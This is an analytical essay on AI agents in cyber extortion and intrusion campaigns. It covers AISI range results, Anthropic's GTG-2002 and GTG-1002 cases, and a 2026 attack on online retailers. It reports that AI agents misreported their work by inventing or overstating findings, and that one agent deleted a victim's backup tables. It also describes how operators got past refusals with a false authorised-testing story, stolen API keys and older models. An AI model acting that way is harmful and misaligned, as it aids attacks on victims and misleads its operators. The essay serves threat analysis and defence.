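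Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The seven unfinished attempts must therefore have averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

In May AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the later version of Mythos Preview would do at least this much better than the earlier one nearly one time in five even if the two were equally good. But a small gain in reliability at each step can also have a large effect over 32 steps. In the one-try model above, an agent has to get about 96 per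 cent of its steps right to finish three runs in ten, and about 98 per cent to finish six.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. No model finished with a budget below 30 million, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit. A full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, a small expense for an attacker seeking a ransom.

AISI concluded from the April results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access and someone had directed it to do so. The payroll company, which had not fixed a known flaw in its remote-access product, might well be such a target. AISI was more cautious about well-defended networks because of how it builds its ranges.

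Another reason for caution is that AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Real intruders also take shortcuts, but a shortcut that exists only because of how researchers set up a test would not help anyone attack a company.

### Industrial controls and later models

Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, involves operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. Mythos Preview could not finish it in April, but this was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. In May the newer checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. This is further evidence that the improvement on The Last Ones was real. The improvement came without a new model release, so a test result can go out of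 date even if the model's name stays the same. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic's partners had also received the newer checkpoint.

In July, AISI published results for two open models on The Last Ones, and both were behind the leading closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it roughly level with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI could not tell from the runs whether these models lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

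The open models were much cheaper, however. A run of 100 million tokens cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. The extra runs help only if some of them get past the step where the others stall.

Irregular has published results from its own multi-stage tests of GPT-6 Astra. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company designed the tests because isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of real campaigns and the way their steps depend on one another. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 59 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 27 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On isolated network-attack tasks, Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 94 per cent. The older model could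 thus do nearly all of the separate tasks but failed most of its attempts at the long scenarios. The two sets of tests differ in other ways, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much harder it is to link steps together. Irregular did this work with OpenAI, which had an interest in the result.

### Cyber time horizons

To measure how fast models improve, AISI uses a suite of narrower, self-contained tasks, because two ranges are too few. The tasks include working out what a program does without its source code and breaking into a web application. Human experts completed more than a third of the tasks while being timed. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take.

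AISI then runs a model on all the tasks and works out how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's cyber time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time an expert would need, at which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

Even an agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each task would finish a campaign of five successive tasks only about a third of the time, unless it could go back and repair its failures.

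In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, which raised the implied yearly growth from almost threefold to almost sixfold. When AISI left out any single model, the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from the results of METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering.

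Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI does not know whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Larger token budgets cannot explain the jump, because AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. Greater efficiency may explain part of it, because newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off fewer of their runs. Newer models are also more reliable on hard tasks, but they do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

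The size of the jump is hard to measure because the models hardly ever failed, so their results cannot be used to estimate the task length at which they would start to fail. In May the suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit.

The token limit affects the results almost as much as the choice of tasks. The number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work would take billions, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of frontier models rose from about two hours to about 14, and the trend over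 the past year became about 60 per cent steeper. The 14-hour figure is best treated as an extrapolation, because it exceeds the longest task in the suite as it stood in May. But a larger budget clearly raises the horizon, and a well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

### What changes when someone is watching

AISI's ranges were easier than real networks in several ways. They had no security team or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. A simulated network of machines, services and planted flaws also has no employees. This helps the agent because nobody notices a strange login or phones the IT department, but it also means the agent can't deceive employees, as real intruders routinely do.

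The missing alarms matter most for recovery from errors. Take again the agent that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, and let it retry as often as it likes. If nobody is watching, it always finishes eventually. Now suppose that each failed try carries a 20 per cent chance that a defender notices and throws the agent out. Its chance of getting past a step is then

0.9 / (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.978

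and its chance of getting past all 32 is about one half. The 20 per cent is invented, and in a real company it would depend on what the agent tried and who was on duty that weekend. But persistence is a large part of what gets newer models through a long range, and a defender makes persistence costly.

There is little direct evidence on how well agents avoid detection. Irregular tests evasion as a separate skill, and Astra scored 52 per cent on it, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra improved on its predecessor in Irregular's other tests, so evasion may be improving more slowly than other skills. This finding is tentative because the evasion suite has only 22 challenges across three kinds of task.

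AISI also tested what capable models could do in a defended cloud environment of its own. Over two weeks, its engineers and security staff used several leading models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The exercise shows that models can find openings in a professionally run system, but because AISI's own staff ran the search, it does not show that an agent could use them unnoticed.

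The research organisation RAND has called for tests with active defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also describes a model that built on the progress a different model had made earlier on the same system, which saved time and money. This is another reason real attempts are not independent. If the payroll company removed one intruder but not the accounts he had created, the next intruder might start halfway through the attack.

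AISI announced in April 2026 that it would build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. It had posted no results from such a range on its blog by 26 October. News that Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened network came in December. Irregular had earlier assessed that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

The two findings may be compatible. Part of Irregular's testing used current commercial software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw, whereas the builders of a range normally include a route to the goal. A network can also be called "hardened" because it has every update installed and no unnecessary privileges, even if nobody is monitoring it. The December result's relevance to a company with a security team depends on whether anyone could detect the agent and respond to it.

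### Networks built by university researchers

Before any model had finished The Last Ones, Singer and colleagues got weaker models through whole networks by reducing the work the models had to do. They built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, some based on real breaches. Their system, Incalmo, reached a valuable machine or file in 37 of the networks, compared with three for the best existing AI attack system.

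In Incalmo, the language model only plans. It chooses among five kinds of task: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, look for information, or copy data out. Conventional programs carry out the task with established tools and a library of known exploits. A database stores the results about the network, so the model can look them up instead of keeping them all in its memory. One other component works out which machines the system could reach next, and another keeps control of the machines it has already taken.

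One of the networks imitates the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, in which attackers took data from 48 databases. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo first broke into a web server that gave it no further access. The model then chose a second server, where Incalmo found stored login details and used them to copy the data from all 48 databases. The detour would have ended the run under the one-try rule, but here it only delayed it.

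Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Incalmo succeeded in most of the networks even with a small model, Claude Haiku 3.5. A good harness can evidently make up for much of a model's weakness, so testing a model in a simple harness may understate what a skilled attacker could do with that model.

The 37 out of 40 is not comparable with Mythos Preview's six out of ten, because Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if the system obtained a single valuable asset, whereas The Last Ones requires control of the entire network. Incalmo also got its exploits from a library and attacked only known vulnerabilities. Results were poor when language models carried out the tasks in place of the conventional programs. Those were 2025 models, and the exploits that Mythos Preview and Astra have since written suggest that this part of the work has become easier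 for models. Like AISI's ranges, the 40 networks had no defenders.

### Where the ranges stop

The Last Ones ends when the agent controls the network. The goal is to copy out key data files in ten of Singer and colleagues' networks, and to take full control of key machines in the other 30. In each case, the people who built the network decided beforehand what was valuable.

Nobody had labelled the payroll company's files in this way. To find the directors' email thread about the earlier leak, an attacker would have to read through everything else and recognise why the thread was different. The attacker would then have to judge who would be harmed if it came out, and how much the company would pay to prevent that. No range tests any of these steps or includes a demand, a deadline or a negotiation.

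These stages are also harder to score, because a program can automatically check whether an agent controls a server or has copied a particular file, but not whether a frightened director would pay.

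## The 2025 data extortion of 17 organisations with Claude Code

In the summer of 2025, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, for break-ins and for the stages that AISI's ranges leave out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) covers the campaign under the label GTG-2002. The campaign is the first well-documented case in which a criminal used one agent for every stage of coercion up to the demand.

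The operator targeted at least 17 organisations in about a month, in government, health care, the emergency services and religion. A defence contractor and a financial institution were among those whose data was stolen. The operator threatened to publish the data Claude had copied, but did not encrypt any of it. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, but occasionally higher, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

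The figure of 17 is less certain than the headlines suggested. Anthropic wrote in its full report that the campaign was "potentially affecting" 17 organisations, and in a shorter summary Anthropic (2025) wrote that the operator had "targeted" them. It did not say how many received a demand. The reported dates also differ. The Hacker News (2025) puts the thefts in July, Anthropic later wrote that it had identified the activity in June, and Gizmodo's *Chatbot's Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* says the operation lasted more than three months. If Gizmodo is right, the 17 may be the targets from only one month.

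Anthropic calls this way of working "vibe hacking", a term it credits to security researchers. *Entrepreneur* explains it as a play on "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in plain English and let an AI write it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the operator sets a general goal, such as stealing data from a group of targets, and the AI studies each network, writes and runs scripts, summarises the results and repeats this until it has finished. The operator often doesn't understand the network under attack.

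### From the first scan to the stolen files

The GTG-2002 operator seems to have understood networks fairly well. The operator used a configuration file to give Claude Code standing instructions for every session, including preferred methods of attack, rules for ranking targets and a false explanation of the work's purpose. Anthropic describes the file as a guide and says Claude still chose how to get into a network and which data to take.

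The first of the report's five phases was reconnaissance. Claude built tools that scanned thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways employees use to reach their employer's network from outside, and sorted the possible ways in by country and type of technology. The operator had no fixed list of victims and took whatever the scans and public sources turned up. At this stage, the operator mainly decided what made a target worth pursuing. Anthropic claims "high success rates" in finding vulnerable systems but gives no numbers.

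In the second phase, access and credentials, Claude mapped networks from the inside and identified the most important machines, such as database servers and the domain controllers that manage user logins. It also extracted several sets of credentials. Anthropic describes this as real-time support and guidance during live intrusions, which suggests that a person was directing the work as it happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) adds that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs, but does not explain whether Claude's scans led to that access or the operator obtained it some other way. If the operator already had working logins, Claude contributed little to initial access in those cases.

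Human help probably mattered a lot in this campaign. The first model to finish AISI's simulated company network alone did not appear until April 2026, and the models of mid-2025 were much weaker. But a model that gets stuck halfway can still be very useful to someone who knows how to get it unstuck.

In the third phase, the operator used Claude to develop malware. Claude altered an existing tunnelling tool, which carries traffic covertly in and out of a network, so that Windows' built-in antivirus software would not recognise it, and also wrote a replacement from scratch. When the first attempts failed, Claude supplied other ways of hiding the programs. The operator decided what the malware was for and had Claude make it look like ordinary Microsoft software.

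In the fourth phase, Claude copied data from the victims' systems and analysed it. The data included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents covered by US arms-export rules. Claude extracted thousands of individual records and organised them by how they could be used to make money. According to Anthropic, the operator let Claude decide which data to take.

The attacker still needed to check Claude's results. Anthropic reported in November that Claude frequently overstated its findings in a later espionage campaign and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work. The August case study mentions no such errors, but the model it describes dates from the same few months and probably made some too. Invented findings waste an intruder's time, and they are a bigger problem in a ransom note, because the victim can check them and may conclude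 that the rest is a bluff.

### How the stolen files set the price

In the fifth phase, extortion, Claude analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, then generated ransom notes. The operator put the notes on the compromised systems, where they appeared at start-up. The notes contained exact financial figures, employee numbers and a contact address created for that victim, and threatened penalties that increased the longer the victim delayed. Anthropic doesn't say how often the operator changed the amount Claude suggested.

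The report does not explain how the ransom demands were priced. Its notes and plans are simulations that Anthropic's investigators wrote after studying files from the real operation. They show the kind of material Claude produced, but not its actual text. The simulated "profit plan" starts with the victim's budget, cash, investments and payroll. The simulated ransom note presents the demand as a fraction of what the victim stands to lose in contracts, fines and lawsuits.

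As in the payroll example, a victim has reason to pay a ransom only if it is below (p − q) × L, the loss from publication times the amount by which payment lowers the risk of publication. The victim also cannot pay more than it can raise. Suppose (p − q) × L is $1 million for both a charity with $300,000 in the bank and a manufacturer with $20 million. An attacker who wants the most money would ask the charity for just under $300,000 and the manufacturer for just under $1 million. An outsider would have to guess the charity's reserves, but an attacker who has its accounts can look them up, so the charity cannot credibly claim to have less.

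A victim's financial accounts are much less useful for estimating how much it is willing to pay. They don't show how far the victim trusts the attacker to keep a promise, or how much its directors fear bad publicity. Anthropic wrote that Claude calculated "optimal ransom amounts", but "optimal" is too strong unless someone knows which victims paid, and how much.

Claude also tailored the threats to each victim's sector. The simulated note to a defence contractor contains threats of disclosure to export-control, defence and tax authorities, as well as to customers, competitors and the press. The simulated plan for an organisation funded by donations includes threats to expose salaries and sell the donor list. Such tailoring used to require someone who knew the industry or was willing to research it. Threats to inform a regulator are weakened by the victim's ability to report the breach itself,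 which many data-protection laws require. They work better when the stolen files reveal an earlier violation, such as the payroll directors' agreement to keep quiet about a leak.

The plans offered fallback routes in case a victim refused. The operator could sell the data to other criminals or demand money from the individuals named in it, such as major donors. A layered option combined these: start with the organisation, press individuals at the same time and fall back on selling the data. (Extortion of individuals from their stolen data has a section of its own below.)

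Such a plan makes the threat to publish or sell the data after a refusal more believable, because the attacker would earn something from a buyer. But it also makes it harder to believe that payment will end the matter. With a loss of $1 million, p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, the victim should pay up to $600,000. If the victim suspects that a buyer is waiting, p might rise to 0.9 and q to 0.6, and the most it should pay falls to $300,000. Pressing the donors at the same time would be even worse for the attacker, since the organisation would soon hear about it. The simulated note promises to delete the data on payment, but an unknown operator had no record of keeping such promises.

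A deadline of two or three days leaves a victim little time to consult the police or work out what it has lost. It also leaves a public body little time to get approval for a payment, so Schelling's warning about deadlines too short for the victim to comply applies.

### The false claim of authorised testing

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the operator falsely claimed in the configuration file to be a security tester under contract with the targeted companies.

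Penetration testers break into networks with the owners' permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. They scan the same systems as criminals, steal the same kinds of credentials and use many of the same tools, but their work is legal because the network's owner has agreed to it. A model normally has no way to check that agreement with the owner, and any proof the user offers is only more text from the same person. If a model refused every such request, it would be of little use to genuine testers, many of whom work for small firms.

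Splitting up the work makes the problem harder, because a request to check whether a password works, or to summarise a database, looks routine on its own. Anthropic made this point in November about the espionage campaign. The operators of that campaign had also posed as employees of security firms in September, weeks after Anthropic publicly described the same trick.

Even a real record as a security tester does not rule out extortion. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an intruder who claimed that two companies he had broken into and extorted had also paid him bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000, which are rewards for outsiders who report flaws.

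The cover story explains the early phases of GTG-2002 better than the last phase. A tester might conceivably want a mock ransom note for a training exercise, but has no use for a price list of donor records or a plan to extort the donors. Anthropic doesn't explain how the operator got Claude to continue at that point. Its simulated summary of a session openly states the aim of turning access into money, so the cover story may have become less convincing without this stopping the operation. Checking the whole sequence of requests would have been more likely to catch the operation than checking each request separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have since set up verification programmes that instead require organisations to apply before they get access to the companies' strongest cyber models.

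### Account bans, classifiers and stolen keys

Anthropic banned the operator's accounts when it discovered the campaign. It also began developing a classifier (an automated screening tool) for this kind of activity and a second detection method. It shared technical indicators, which are traces that help others recognise an attack, with partners and authorities. According to the BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers*, Anthropic also reported the cases it had found to the authorities.

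Anthropic took all of these steps after the thefts. A banned operator loses the account but keeps the stolen data and can go on making demands without Claude. Anthropic published no figures on how many attacks the new classifier catches or how many genuine testers it blocks. The August case study also contains no list of indicators. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises the November report for the same omission, because without indicators defenders cannot tell whether they were among the victims. Anthropic seems to have accepted this criticism, as its September 2026 report includes indicators for several cases.

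That report also describes a way around account bans. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model and determine who is billed. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, took keys from the companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. To Anthropic, the traffic appeared to come from the keys' owners. Banning the account cuts off a company that is itself a victim, and the attacker switches to another key.

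Data extortion with Claude continued after the 2025 bans. One Russian-speaking criminal in the 2026 report stole about 26 gigabytes of data from a victim and tried to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it, from either the victim or buyers. The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026) reports another campaign against four Ukrainian organisations. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards, but its older models were evidently enough for these attackers. These cases don't show whether the classifier works, because nobody outside Anthropic knows how many attempts it stopped early.

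### One operator against a team

Anthropic concluded from GTG-2002 that AI lets a single operator achieve the impact of an entire cybercriminal team. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told The Verge that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had remained "very much in the loop directing operations". It had a reason to play up the campaign in August and to play it down in November, when it was presenting a newer one as an escalation. The November wording fits the details of the case study better.

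Klein's claim was also limited to what a sophisticated individual can now do, and the methods in the configuration file support the view that this operator was sophisticated. GTG-2002 is therefore evidence that AI can save a capable criminal a great deal of labour, but it provides little evidence about what AI can do for beginners.

Anthropic declined to name the victims, and nobody has published how many paid. Gizmodo called the scheme the most profitable AI cybercrime so far, but described the proceeds as unclear in the same article. If all 17 organisations had received demands in the usual range and paid in full, the operator would have collected between $1.3 million and $8.5 million, but the operator may have collected nothing.

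Three criminal cases offer a rough comparison. KrebsOnSecurity's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty in Snowflake Extortions* (2026) covers the theft of data from customers of the cloud company Snowflake and does not mention any use of AI in the theft. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* describes a group that allegedly used generative AI. LB.ua's *В Україні викрили міжнародне хакерське угруповання* (2026) reports that Ukrainian prosecutors and the FBI uncovered an alleged ransomware organisation, some of whose members came from the old Conti gang.

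| Case | People | Organisations | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 2025 | One, according to Anthropic | At least 17 targeted | Usually $75,000 to $500,000 demanded from each; payments unknown |
| Snowflake customers, 2024 | At least two | At least 165 | Over $2.5 million paid |
| Korean group, 2025–26 | Seven suspects, plus hired callers | About 90 hacked, 38 threatened | About $272,000 demanded in total |
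| Group uncovered in Ukraine | At least 27 | At least 28 that paid | Over $40.5 million paid |

The number of organisations attacked is a poor measure of what AI added. The Snowflake thieves hit about 20 a month, slightly more than GTG-2002, because they could use the same method on every victim. They had stolen passwords to accounts that lacked multi-factor authentication. GTG-2002 attacked separate organisations with different networks, and exploring each network normally takes people and time. If Claude replaced a team, it was probably in exploring these networks and reading the victims' files.

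However, companies paid the group uncovered in Ukraine about $1.4 million each on average, nearly three times the top of GTG-2002's usual range. One American company faced a demand for $10 million and paid half after negotiations. The group also encrypted files, which gave it leverage that GTG-2002 lacked, and it used AI to automate phone calls, so it isn't an example of a team without AI. But the comparison suggests that a lone operator who can break in as a team would doesn't necessarily make as much money.

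The Korean group allegedly recruited people over Telegram to phone and text employees of the hacked organisations and press them to pay. Its ringleader had worked in penetration testing and, according to the police, greatly expanded the operation after he began using generative AI heavily in August. Assessments of how much AI helps attackers rarely come from anyone other than AI companies, though the newspaper gives no figures for before and after. Even with AI, the group used human callers to apply the pressure, and it asked for only about $7,000 per organisation.

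Outside experts who commented on GTG-2002 had little information beyond Anthropic's account. In *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier called the case scary and a significant improvement on what was possible a few years earlier. One reader objected in a comment that AI vendors like to oversell how dangerous their agents are. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast on North Korean hackers, told the BBC that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves", and that many ransomware intrusions still begin with phishing emails and known kinds of software flaws.

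Nobody appears to have announced an arrest by early December 2026. Klein said only that the campaign seemed to come from one person outside the United States. No victim seems to have described the attack publicly, and no other investigator has confirmed Anthropic's version. Victims that paid for silence would have little reason to come forward, and those that refused may never have learned that an AI had read their accounts.

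## Break-ins without a ransom demand: GTG-1002 and the online retailers

The GTG-2002 operator directed Claude during live intrusions. In two later campaigns, people did less of the intrusion work, but neither campaign is known to have led to a ransom demand. One was an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and calls GTG-1002. In the other, a criminal used AI agents to attack online retailers in the summer of 2026 and stole their customers' card details.

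### GTG-1002

Anthropic attributes GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions and named no victims.

The group had built a framework around Claude Code. After a person entered a target, the framework split the attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Like Incalmo, it kept track of what the model had found. Claude mostly used ordinary open-source tools for security testing.

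People made the decisions at a few fixed points: choosing the targets, approving the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, authorising the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and deciding which data to take and keep. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude spent two to six hours on the work, including sorting the data by intelligence value, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

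Claude also documented its progress, so another operator could take over. Anthropic found signs that the group passed its access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

Besides reporting the credentials that didn't work, Claude presented public information to the operators as "critical discoveries". Anthropic concluded that the operators had to check every claimed result carefully, and that such errors remained an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its estimates of how much time the operators spent may leave out much of this checking, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude.

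### The dispute over the 80 to 90 per cent

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. It bases this on the pace and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. No person types that fast, so software was clearly driving Claude, but the pace doesn't establish a percentage, and Anthropic doesn't explain what it counted. If an agent tries 990 passwords at the payroll company and a person makes ten decisions, the agent has taken 99 per cent of the actions, even if the person chose the company, approved the break-in and picked the files to steal.

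The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein of Anthropic said this was the hardest part and took a lot of human work. He also said that Claude had to wait for a person to review its list of a target's systems before testing them, so the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic". He thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people, but this figure comes from the company that makes the model and isn't based on a comparison group.

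Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators and that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and detectable with existing products. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, which may have helped those organisations but didn't let the public check the report. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had stepped in.

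Others doubted the whole story. Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things nobody else could.

Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, found the 90 per cent figure hard to accept. She told Live Science in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were trivial but thought the critics had missed the importance of the AI largely orchestrating them.

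Tentler's objection is weaker now that security researchers have recovered criminals' own records of Claude carrying out break-ins, including records from the retailer campaign. These make Anthropic's account of how Claude was used in GTG-1002 more plausible, though they don't confirm what happened there. The exact percentage remains impossible to check.

The attribution to China is also hard to assess. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and said the attackers kept office hours and took weekends off, but he said he couldn't reveal all the evidence. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

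### The online retailers

The retailer campaign left much better evidence because the security company Gambit recovered a server the operator had used. Eyal Sela's *Autonomous AI Agents are breaking into hundreds of Online Retailers* (2026), Gambit's interim report, traces the campaign back to July 2026. The operator was still active when the report appeared on 22 September.

The operator started with a ranking of websites by traffic, picked out the shops and removed those on standard platforms, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026). The remaining shops ran more custom code, which was more likely to contain unfixed flaws.

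Three open-source agents did most of the remaining work. Strix searched the shops for vulnerabilities. In nine days in August it ran 146 times against 138 hosts, averaging about three scans at once. Cairn took a target and an objective, such as administrator access, and worked for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or was told to stop. Hermes coordinated the campaign and also attacked some targets directly.

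Strix and Cairn ran on Chinese open models. Newer models refused the operator's requests, but this didn't stop the campaign, because the operator ran Hermes on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

In one completed project, Cairn got past a shop's login page and its second authentication step, took over the server and used credentials it found there to reach further systems. It could eventually decrypt stored card numbers, according to @IT's *ECサイトを侵害してカード情報60万件超が流出 複数のAIエージェントが役割分担*. AISI's ranges test this kind of chain, but Cairn carried it out on a real company's systems. Cairn chose its route as it went, so the attacks differed from victim to victim.

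The operator typed 1,951 prompts into Hermes over 260 sessions, only a few for each target. Most were short orders in Chinese to start an attack or take a general next step. In some, the operator supervised more closely, for instance by asking whether a target was worth the trouble or correcting the placement of a piece of code. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gambit doesn't link the campaign to any named group or country.

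### What Gambit could verify

From 10 to 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit could examine only 48 of the projects because the other 57 had been deleted, so a success rate based on these numbers would be unreliable.

Sela used three kinds of evidence: stolen data and tools on the server, malicious code on live websites, and the agents' logs and reports. Much of the malicious code consisted of skimmers, scripts that copy card details as customers type them at checkout.

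| Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|
| At least 600,000 unexpired card records stolen from two companies | The stolen data on the operator's server |
| Skimmers at 19 named victims | Gambit found the skimmers |
| Skimmers ordered for at least 27 named victims | The operator's instructions; for eight of these victims, Gambit found no skimmer |
| At least 27 companies compromised | A mixture of all three kinds, including some claims by the agents that Gambit could not check independently |

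The card theft is the best supported of these findings. Playtech's *Hackerii folosesc inteligența artificială pentru a fura datele cardurilor bancare* reports that Gambit's researchers also worked with fraud-prevention specialists to check the records. The number of skimmers is less certain. Sela's introduction mentions five companies, while Constantin and etailment give 19, and Constantin adds more than 100 other infected websites.

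The count of 27 compromised companies is less certain still. Where Gambit couldn't check an agent's claim, it accepted the claim if the logs also showed signs of success, such as a server's response or a list of accessed files. Sela justifies this by saying that the claims Gambit could check had proved accurate. But those claims are not a fair sample, because invented thefts don't leave data on the server to check, as real ones do. False claims are therefore more likely to be among the unverified ones. Sela acknowledges possible errors but expects the true scale to be larger than reported.

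### Twenty-five dollars a target

The headline figure of $25 is the average cost of a scan. The operator's records list 101 completed scans, costing $25.46 on average and between $3.13 and $79.31 each. As @IT points out, this figure doesn't cover everything needed to break into a company.

The operator's account with a service that sells access to many models showed $7,005.71 spent over four weeks. Gambit estimates the total reached $12,000 to $18,000 after three busier weeks. Dividing that by the 27 companies gives roughly $440 to $670 per compromised company, which is very little for access to a company's systems. The AI cost per company was probably even lower, because the bill covers about seven weeks and the operator also compromised other companies in that time. The estimate excludes the servers and the operator's own time.

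Some attackers avoid paying for AI by running models on a victim's cloud account. Google's incident responders dealt with several such cases in 2026, which cost individual victims up to $1 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

### The cleanup that destroyed a victim's data

At a bicycle retailer, an agent created working tables in the shop's database and later ran a cleanup to remove them. The deletion rule also matched backup tables that the retailer's administrators had made, and @IT reports that 180 tables were lost.

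This mistake would have seriously weakened an extortion attempt. If the operator had no copy of the tables, they had nothing to offer the retailer in return for payment. The deletion may also have alerted the retailer to the break-in, and a skimmer earns money only until someone notices it.

Some of the destruction was deliberate. Hermes was under written instructions to erase card data from a shop's database after copying it. A victim of such an agent could lose data even if the attacker had no interest in extortion.

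### Other agent-run intrusions in 2026

A break-in at nine Mexican government agencies required much more human attention per victim. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes how one operator used Claude Code against them between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Researchers recovered records of 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands the AI carried out, or about 120 prompts per agency and five commands per prompt. The operator also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analyse data from the agencies' servers, and used the results to give Claude new tasks. The breach exposed data including tax records and patient files.

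In another case, known as Bissa Scanner, AI was less directly involved in the attack. A conventional scanning program compromised more than 900 systems, and the operator used Claude Code to maintain the program and decide which victims to focus on.

Check Point Research notes that all the operations in its digest were exposed by attackers' mistakes or AI providers' monitoring, and none by a victim's own defences. The retailer campaign also came to light through the operator's own server. Attackers who run open models on their own machines and avoid such mistakes may therefore be missing from the evidence.

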